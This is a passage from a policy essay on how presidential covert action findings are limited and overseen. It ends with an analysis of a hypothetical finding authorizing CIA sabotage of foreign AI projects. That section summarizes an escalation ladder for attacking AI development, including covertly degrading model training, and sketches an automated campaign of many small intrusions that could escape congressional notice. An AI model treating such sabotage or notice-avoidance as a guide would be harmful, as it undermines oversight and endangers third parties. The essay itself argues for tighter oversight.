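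The overall case against broadly drafted findings is stronger for operations that could kill people or draw in a new country. Requiring a presidential decision each time the agency distributes leaflets or plants articles would mostly waste the president's attention. It is hard to design a limit that separates these two kinds of operation without relying on the agency's own judgment.

### A second approval for riskier operations

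Presidents have often required another approval for the riskier steps under a finding, beginning with Carter's memoranda of notification. This extra approval can constrain the CIA. The State Department got the agency to promise in writing that it was not trying to overthrow Ethiopia's government, and Biden's rules required officials from outside the agency to review each proposed drone target.

The usual weakness of a requirement for second approval is its trigger, the condition that makes the approval necessary. If the CIA decides when an operation is risky, it can avoid the second approval by judging the risk to be low. A trigger works better when outsiders can check whether it has been met, as with a new country, a new partner or the first use of explosives. Even then, the reviewers may favor escalation, as they did in 1984 over the mining of Nicaraguan harbors.

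Radsan proposes that the president publish more of the internal process, including when, if ever, the CIA may skip the usual committees and go straight to the president. He also wants the attorney general to rule on legality, as someone more independent of the intelligence agencies than lawyers at the CIA or the NSC, though he concedes that Robert Kennedy, as attorney general, did not always restrain plots against Fidel Castro. Publishing the process would not reveal any operation, and it would let Congress and the public notice when a president had removed a step. A statute could make the arrangement last, but Radsan is unsure whether Congress has the constitutional power to require it.

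### Expiry dates and annual reviews

In October 1969 the Nixon administration adopted an unusually strict rule requiring the 303 Committee to conduct an annual review of every covert action it had approved. Any operation that went twelve months without a review ended automatically, according to the State Department. The CIA therefore lost its authority to continue an operation if officials forgot about it or preferred not to discuss it.

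The rule applied only to operations the committee had approved, and most CIA projects never reached the committee. The rule may also have weakened quickly. In February 1970 a new directive made the CIA director, whose agency ran the operations, responsible for ensuring that the annual reviews took place. Kissinger had recommended this arrangement to Nixon on the committee's behalf in *Responsibility for the Conduct, Supervision and Coordination of Covert Action Operations*. The State Department's account of the directive mentions the annual review but not automatic termination, so the termination requirement may have lapsed.

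The director submitted yearly status reports on each approved operation. But the committee was meeting less and less often, and a report written by the agency is a poor substitute for a discussion in which someone else can object. When Carter's officials examined one long-running publishing program in 1977, they found that nobody had recently done a comprehensive review of its objectives.

The State Department does not name any operation that ended under Nixon's rule. Several ended in those years because someone noticed that circumstances had changed:

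- In June 1969, four months before the rule, the 303 Committee ended covert support for Haitian exiles. A memorandum had warned that the program could interfere with the embassy's efforts to open a dialogue with President Duvalier, as the State Department recounts.
- The CIA gave notice that it was rescinding a covert action in Libya. Nelson, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director for Operations, Central Intelligence Agency (Nelson)*, explained that the original case for it had assumed the new regime's policies were still taking shape.
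- After the September 1973 coup in Chile, the chairman of the 40 Committee agreed with the CIA that earlier approvals were no longer valid, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. The CIA would have to submit any new plans.

One of the canceled Chilean plans was supposed to run through June 1974, but the change in circumstances ended it about nine months early. When a finding includes its assumptions, reviewers can check whether they still hold. Counterterrorism findings last so long partly because they rest on the assumption that terrorism is a threat, which will probably never stop being true.

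President Ford's February 1976 order required the NSC to consider twice a year whether ongoing covert operations were still appropriate, according to the Church Committee. In describing the order, the committee mentions no penalty for missing a review. Frequent reviews with no consequence are easier to postpone than a yearly review that can end the program.

The idea of automatic expiry returned after Iran-Contra. In a letter to the Senate committee's leaders on August 7, 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan agreed that findings should "sunset" at intervals unless the president continued them. But he wrote that the existing statutes were adequate and that he would make the change through executive procedures, which he did that October in NSDD-286.

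The congressional Iran-Contra committees wanted to put the rule into law. Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report*, a memorandum to the White House counsel, summarizes their recommendation that every finding lapse after one year unless the president certified that it was still in the national interest. In 1991 Congress adopted many of their other proposals, including a requirement that findings be written and a ban on using a finding to break a statute, but it left out the one-year limit.

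Under the committees' proposal, the year would run whether or not anyone held a review. Under the White House directive, the president had 30 days to renew a finding after the annual review ended, so if officials never finished the review, the 30 days never began. Nixon's rule dealt with that problem by penalizing a missed review, but it let an operation continue after the review without a new presidential signature. A stronger rule would combine the fixed date with a required signature.

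The executive could also drop its own rule at any time, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) notes about such directives in general. Daugherty writes that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton kept Reagan's directive without substantive changes, and that the annual review put existing programs through the same stages as new ones.

If the expiry provision was kept, presidents must have renewed the 1986 counterterrorism finding, or exempted it, about a dozen times for it to survive until 2001. That would be some evidence that renewal becomes routine when the threat persists and no president wants to be responsible for letting the authority lapse.

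A routine renewal could still be useful if Congress received it. In early 1985 nobody had briefed the new leaders of the intelligence committees on the previous year's finding, and an annual certificate would have given them the text. Renewal would also help within the CIA. Daugherty reports that officers there usually change assignments every two or three years, so the people running a program may know less about its history than long-serving congressional staff.

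The committees already hold their own review each spring, and their staff hold one every quarter. Daugherty concluded in 2004 that Congress knew about every covert program. Panetta's disclosure of the kill teams five years later showed he was too optimistic, because a review can cover only the programs the agency reports.

The expiry proposal has not returned in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027.

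### Refusing the money

Daugherty considers Congress's control of money equivalent to a veto. He explains that funds for a covert action program are "fenced," so the CIA may not add money from elsewhere or spend the program's funds on anything else. He also lists plans that presidents dropped after the committees objected. Soon after Reagan took office, the House committee persuaded the White House by letter to abandon a program in Africa. Reagan later had to rescind a finding aimed at Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, reportedly because legislators thought the plan might kill him.

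These cases suggest that the committees can stop a program before the president has invested much in it. It is unclear whether the presidents found the objections convincing or feared losing money and goodwill for other programs. Either way, the committees had to know what the president was planning before they could object.

The Nicaragua case shows that refusing money can limit a finding, but not always. The Senate committee's refusal in 1983 forced Reagan to sign a new finding. When Congress cut off all military aid to the contras in October 1984, Reagan ordered his staff to find a way to keep supporting them, according to the American Presidency Project. The staff relied on foreign and private donors. The 1991 law makes that harder because it requires a finding for any covert action, whichever agency runs it and wherever the money comes from.

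Limited notice also weakens Congress's control over funding. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Gang of Eight could urge the committees not to refill the CIA's reserve, but only if they told the other members about the operation. Congress may also be too generous with a popular program. Daugherty has seen it offer more money than a program could use, and after September 11 the committees were unwilling to refuse the CIA anything.

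Recent attempts to restrict operations through legislation have made little progress. The Senate narrowly rejected the 2025 measure on attacks around Venezuela, and Senator Wyden's 2026 amendments, which may or may not have concerned covert action, got no hearing in committee.

### A written list of excluded acts

A finding could also list what agencies may not do under it. Daugherty writes that findings are rarely more than two pages long and that a separate document sets out the plan, its limits, the risks and the resources. If people might die, even by accident, the document carries the label "Lethal Finding" when it goes to Congress. Exclusions would fit well in the supporting document, and under the White House directive of 1987 Congress received a copy of such a document with each finding.

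The main benefit of an exclusion is that the CIA needs an amendment to do something it could otherwise have done quietly under the old wording. If a finding forbids attacks on banks, the CIA has to ask the president before attacking one, and other departments and the committees are more likely to hear about it.

Past exclusions have worked unevenly, largely because of how officials worded them. The first Boland Amendment restricted aid by its purpose, so the administration claimed a permitted purpose and kept arming the contras. Similarly, lawyers concluded in 1984 and again in 1998 that the ban on assassination did not cover killing in self-defense. Tenet's rules for the Afghan fighters in December 1998 were more concrete because they tied payment to specific conduct. The fighters may have obeyed similar limits in 2000, when they reported calling off an ambush.

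A list should therefore describe acts, targets and places, and avoid motives where it can. No list can be complete, and a long one may encourage officers to assume that anything missing from it is allowed. The president can also change the list. In 2018 Trump reportedly removed or weakened the ban on cyber operations that might damage critical infrastructure. Only exclusions in a statute, such as the ban on influencing politics inside the United States, bind the president who signs the finding.

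## What a standing finding on AI threats would authorize

As of early December 2026, no news report or released document describes a presidential finding on threats from artificial intelligence (AI). One could still exist, since the 2018 cyber finding stayed out of the press for about two years and became public only because former officials talked.

The CIA might not need a new finding to hack a Chinese AI laboratory. The 2018 finding reportedly lets it carry out destructive hacking against China, and if that authority is still in force, the agency's lawyers could conclude that it covers such a laboratory. A finding on AI threats would matter most for operations other than hacking and for countries the 2018 finding does not cover.

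### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for attacking foreign AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control, or endanger everyone if it didn't.

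In either case, they argue, rival governments would sooner sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed. Governments that understand this should hesitate to race for dominance at all. The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major AI powers. They set out a ladder of measures, roughly as follows:

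1. espionage against a developer's staff, devices and facilities
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading the computation that trains a new AI model
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Under US law, espionage needs no finding, and neither would openly bombing a data center, which would be a military operation. The president would need a finding for measures in between, such as covert sabotage, and for any more violent attack in which the government meant to hide its role. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and want governments to develop more kinds of cyberattack to avoid resorting to physical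 ones.

The proposal calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates by mistake, but covert action depends on hiding who did it. A government could announce the general policy and conceal the individual attacks. A country whose project kept failing would then have to guess who was responsible, and it might guess wrong. If it never noticed the sabotage, the attack would delay the project without deterring anyone.

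*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses more doubt that the standoff would hold. It accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but describes the penalties for breaking the rules as only "hopefully large enough" to keep countries in line. It also allows that governments might end up escalating instead of only threatening to.

Timing is another problem, because a government that planned to act when its rival was on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, might not recognize the moment. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how the United States and China might compete over AGI. Its author, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, warns that AGI might not arrive at a distinct moment or in a way that outsiders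 could observe.

Commentators also disagree about how the victim would react. Stokes, quoted in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), writes that cyberattacks meant to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect some attacks to cause little diplomatic trouble. But such attacks can look more serious to Americans when they imagine being the target. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, describes Chinese hackers deleting a developer's work or taking its data centers offline as "a substantial escalation in the AI race". Chinese officials would probably take the same view of an American attack.

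Wilkins's headline makes Stokes sound more eager for war than his recommendations do. Stokes discusses strikes in the report, but he recommends rehearsing the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

The United States could also pressure China openly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both countries. Unlike secret sabotage, a trade threat comes with a visible demand that China can accept to end the pressure.

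### What the government has ordered so far

Published policy deals mostly with using AI and much less with countering other countries' AI. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, and it replaces a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the directive as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

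The public text authorizes no covert action. It orders a classified annex within 90 days, which would have been by September 3. The annex could contain a finding, but the finding would have to meet the statute's requirements.

NSPM-11 also directs the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The list of possible threats is very broad. It includes foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten US "economic security, and strategic competitiveness". A European regulation that cost American companies sales might qualify. Analyzing such a regulation is ordinary intelligence work, but if a covert action finding borrowed the same wording, the CIA could claim authority to work against the regulation in secret.

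The director, Jay Clayton, has since taken on a much larger role in AI policy. On October 4, Trump put him in charge of a new White House group called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief to the group. Clayton used to be a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He had already called superintelligence a "national security issue" and argued against pausing its development, because other countries would continue.

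None of this suggests a covert campaign. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) says the group also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, reportedly including how Washington should respond to AI incidents. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

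But Clayton's two jobs would overlap if the president did consider a finding, because the Director of National Intelligence also advises on covert action. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, says Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton could therefore help decide which foreign AI counts as a threat, shape policy for the American companies competing with it, and advise on whether to attack it. Someone with no stake in the industrial policy would be a more useful skeptic of such a finding.

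Pressure is building for the US to do more about Chinese technology theft. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept up with it, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Mahmood wants the government to "go on offense" against Chinese theft and sabotage of American AI, starting with action by Congress.

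### Two invented findings

Suppose a president decided to sign a finding. The two below are invented for this example. The first is broad:

> I find that it is important to national security, and necessary to the foreign policy objective of protecting Americans from dangerous technology, for the Central Intelligence Agency, with foreign and private partners, to disrupt foreign artificial intelligence capabilities that threaten the United States.

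The other is narrow, and would also include the usual statements about necessity and national security:

> The armed forces of Country A run Project Lantern, a program to build an AI system for attacking electric grids. For one year, the Central Intelligence Agency may use influence and cyber operations to delay the program at the two sites listed in the annex. The agency may not cause physical damage, create a foreseeable risk to life, disrupt other users of those sites, or act in any other country.

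The broad finding probably satisfies the express conditions in section 3093, because it states an objective, names an agency and discloses that outsiders may take part. Radsan would reject it as not detailed enough, but no court has adopted his test. The finding does not define "capabilities", "threaten" or "disrupt", so the CIA's lawyers would have to define them.

The table compares five kinds of operation, ordered from least to most severe, with both findings and with the six statutory factors for a significant undertaking.

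| Operation | Broad finding | Narrow finding | Factors it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation | Covers it | Covers it, if aimed at Lantern | Often none; diplomatic damage in some cases |
| Supply-chain disruption | Covers it | Does not cover it | Diplomatic damage; perhaps cost and exposure of methods |
| Cyber disruption of a project | Covers it | Covers it at two sites, within the stated limits | Exposure of methods; diplomatic damage; risk to life if other services share the computers |
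| Physical sabotage | Probably covers it | Forbids it | Risk to life; diplomatic damage; exposure of methods; perhaps cost |
| Action on an ally's territory | Covers it, because allies are foreign too | Forbids it | Diplomatic damage, however mild the method |

Any of the five could also meet the funding factor if the money came from the CIA's reserve. The factor on expanding existing authorities would rarely apply under the broad finding, because that finding leaves little to expand.

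### Who would decide, and what Congress would learn

Under either finding, the CIA could probably approve an influence operation by itself, unless the president had ordered otherwise. Such an operation might, for example, encourage foreign officials to doubt that a project was worth its cost. The committees would most likely hear about it at a periodic review, after it had begun. Under the narrow finding, they could compare what they heard with a known aim, delaying one military program, but under the broad one, almost any message that made foreign AI look bad would qualify.

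Propaganda about AI would also be harder to confine to foreign audiences. Researchers and investors in different countries read much of the same material, so a false story about a foreign laboratory could easily mislead Americans. The legal ban on covertly influencing Americans covers only intentional influence, so it would not stop an operation aimed abroad that influenced them by accident.

Supply-chain disruption means delaying or spoiling the goods a project needs. Those goods may pass through companies in several countries, so the broad finding could lead the CIA to operate in countries the president had not considered. The CIA's regulation lists a new country as a reason for a Memorandum of Notification (MON), but officials who considered the harm slight might decide they did not need one. In that case nobody outside the agency would have to approve the operation, even if the delayed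 parts belonged to a hospital or university. Under the narrow finding, the CIA would have to ask the president for an amendment, and the committees would receive it.

Cyber disruption is probably the hardest case to predict. If the president delegated decisions as Trump reportedly did in 2018, the CIA could approve an attack under the broad finding without going to the National Security Council. At least two of the six factors would favor written notice to Congress, but the president could still decide that the attack was too small to require it. An administration could also probably avoid needing a finding by giving the job to the military.

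The results could also be hard to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI model is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the victim may not realize that anyone interfered. For the same reason, if a model turned out badly, the CIA might not know whether its operation was the cause. The law requires agencies to tell the committees about "significant failures", but officers can't do so if they don't know that an operation failed.

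Physical sabotage would make outside review much more likely. The word "disrupt" probably covers damaging a building, but a cautious lawyer might want clearer language before officers risked killing people. The operation would plainly be a significant undertaking, so Congress would be entitled to written notice, subject to the usual exceptions for limited or late notice.

Section 3093, however, would not require a new finding. Under the executive's rules on MONs, the plan should go back to the president, because moving from hacking to explosives is a substantial change in means, but the president can change those rules. A CIA director would almost certainly ask the president before blowing up part of a Chinese data center, though more out of prudence and because of the executive's own rules than because of the wording of the finding.

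An operation on an ally's territory could become necessary if a hostile project rented computers there. The ally might agree to help, and the broad finding allows for foreign partners. If the ally did not know, the discovery of even a forged email could cause a serious rupture in relations. Hendrycks and colleagues order their ladder mainly by how destructive each attack is, which misses this danger. Deceiving an ally's government may be a more serious foreign policy decision than wiping a server in a hostile country.

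Officials who used the same scale to decide which operations needed approval could therefore leave this one to the CIA. Congress would be entitled to written notice if the president judged the likely diplomatic damage serious enough. The State Department might well object, since NSPM-11 assigns it to work with allies on foreign AI threats, but neither model finding requires anyone to consult the department.

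### A capability is harder to define than an enemy

A counterterrorism finding usually concerns people, even when it names nobody. Officials may disagree about whether a particular man belongs to al-Qaeda, but the question has an answer. A finding on "foreign AI capabilities that threaten the United States" would concern what a technology can do, and the same model may help one user write software and another break into a network.

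US officials think that hackers with ties to China probably used an open-source AI tool to get into systems at three agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). The hackers are an obvious target, but because the broad finding is about capabilities, the CIA could also claim authority to act against foreign developers who published or improved the tool, even if they had nothing to do with the break-in. Attacking the developers would not take the tool away from the hackers, because anyone can copy open-source software.

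The number of lawful targets could also grow without anyone amending the finding, because AI systems keep becoming more capable. Mahmood put the American lead over China at about seven months in April 2026. Suppose a finding covered any foreign system at least as capable as the best American one on the day the president signed. If the lead stayed the same, Chinese systems would start to qualify about seven months later, and some might be ordinary products sold to the public.

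The drafters could instead write a threshold that rose with American progress. That would exclude old products, but somebody would have to measure both countries' systems and announce when one had crossed the threshold. If the CIA did the measuring, it would be deciding the scope of its own authority. CNAS recommends building a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of advanced systems. That would help, but Stokes also warns that AGI may be hard to observe.

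Findings have changed much more slowly than AI models. Reagan's 1986 counterterrorism finding was fifteen years old when George W. Bush amended it. Even with annual reviews, several generations of AI models might be released between one review and the next.

The political assumptions behind an AI finding could also be wrong. Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. A president who signed the broad finding to stop a Chinese race for superintelligence could therefore authorize attacks on companies developing ordinary commercial products, such as office software. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services, partly through inspections. The CIA would more likely have to rely on stolen information to do this, and the broad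 finding does not require it to make the distinction at all.

### Many small operations

Until recently, covert action needed a lot of people, which limited how much of it an agency could do. Carter's Angola campaign took about three months to place 219 items in the foreign press. AI could remove much of that limit, and the government is keen to use it. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). He was talking about adopting AI in general, and there is no public evidence that the CIA lets AI systems carry out covert operations by themselves.

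Suppose the CIA, acting under the broad finding, sets up a system that looks for weak points in foreign AI projects and interferes with them slightly. In a year it carries out 2,000 operations, each of which delays its target by half an hour. No single operation delays a project much or endangers anybody, and if one came to light, the affected country would probably only complain. But if all of them hit the same project one after another, they would delay it by 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

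Small risks accumulate in the same way. If each operation had an independent one in 1,000 chance of exposure, the probability of at least one exposure among the 2,000 would be about 86 percent. The chances would not actually be independent, because a defender who found one intrusion would look for others. A year with no exposures is therefore somewhat more likely than calculated here, but a single discovery could reveal much of the campaign.

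Congress might not receive written notice if the executive treated each intrusion as a separate undertaking, because none might be significant on its own. The campaign as a whole would probably meet the factors on cost, methods and diplomatic damage. Section 3093 requires the president to assess "the activity" but does not define its scope. Assessing the whole campaign would be more sensible, because officials would plan and fund it as one operation, and the target country would experience it as one.

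Letting software choose targets might also need its own notice. One of the six factors is whether an activity requires an expansion of authorities for "research, development, or operations". Transferring decisions from officers to a machine looks like an expansion in the everyday sense. But lawyers could reply that the broad finding already gave the CIA authority to disrupt these projects, and that the software is only a faster way to do it. The government may have reasoned similarly about signature strikes.

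The committees would still be entitled to information about the program, and could ask for records of every operation. From a complete log, they might learn more than they usually do about operations run by people. But someone would have to design the system to keep one, and the committees would have to know that the program existed.

Existing rules on AI would probably not require a person to approve each step. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level, but they can be responsible for an operation without having approved it beforehand. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 orders to be updated, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive is a Defense Department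 policy about weapons, so it would be a poor guide for a CIA system that tampers with files.

Reviewing 2,000 trivial operations one by one would waste time, and the reviewers would soon approve them automatically. The important step is to decide, before the first operation, which projects the system may touch, what it may do to them and when it must stop. The narrow finding would settle some of this by confining the system to two sites and turning it off after a year, but it would also need a cap on the total delay or number of intrusions to deal with the problem fully.

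### How quickly would a president have to act?

The best argument for the broad finding is that an AI emergency might leave no time to draft a narrow one. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts in a dialogue between the two countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

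In that situation, officials would urgently need to find out who was responsible. Standing permission to retaliate would not help them do that, and it could make matters worse if the CIA retaliated against a government that had simply lost control of its own AI system. The experts want both governments to prepare for these incidents, which is more useful than authorizing retaliation in advance.

A rival project that suddenly sped up would be a slower emergency. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what might happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely, and write that even a tenfold acceleration could fit a decade of development into a year. At that rate, the rival would make about ten weeks of progress at the old pace during a week of deliberation in Washington. Before 2018, the CIA reportedly needed a year or more to get some cyber operations approved, which would be far too long.

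The president can act quickly without a broad finding, because the law allows oral approval in urgent cases, with a written finding to follow within 48 hours. Notice to Congress can also come afterward. Approval could therefore legally take only about as long as a phone call, and the president would be deciding about an emergency that had actually occurred.

Supporters of a broad finding could reply that a phone call is useless unless the CIA is ready, since gaining access to a well-guarded project might take months. Much of this preparation is allowed without a finding because it is planning or intelligence gathering, but planting code designed to do damage later could itself count as covert action. A president could deal with that by signing a finding that allowed preparation against named projects but reserved the decision to act. In 1984, Casey reportedly made Reagan a similar promise,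 though only orally, that there would be a second finding before any strike.

Some attacks might unfold too fast even for a phone call. Defending American networks from inside would not normally be covert action, since the aim is to protect computers at home. But if a hostile AI system kept attacking from computers abroad, the president might reasonably approve a response in advance, such as cutting those computers off for a day. To be safe, the finding would have to specify what triggered the response, what the CIA could do and for how long, which would make it much closer to the narrow model than the broad one.
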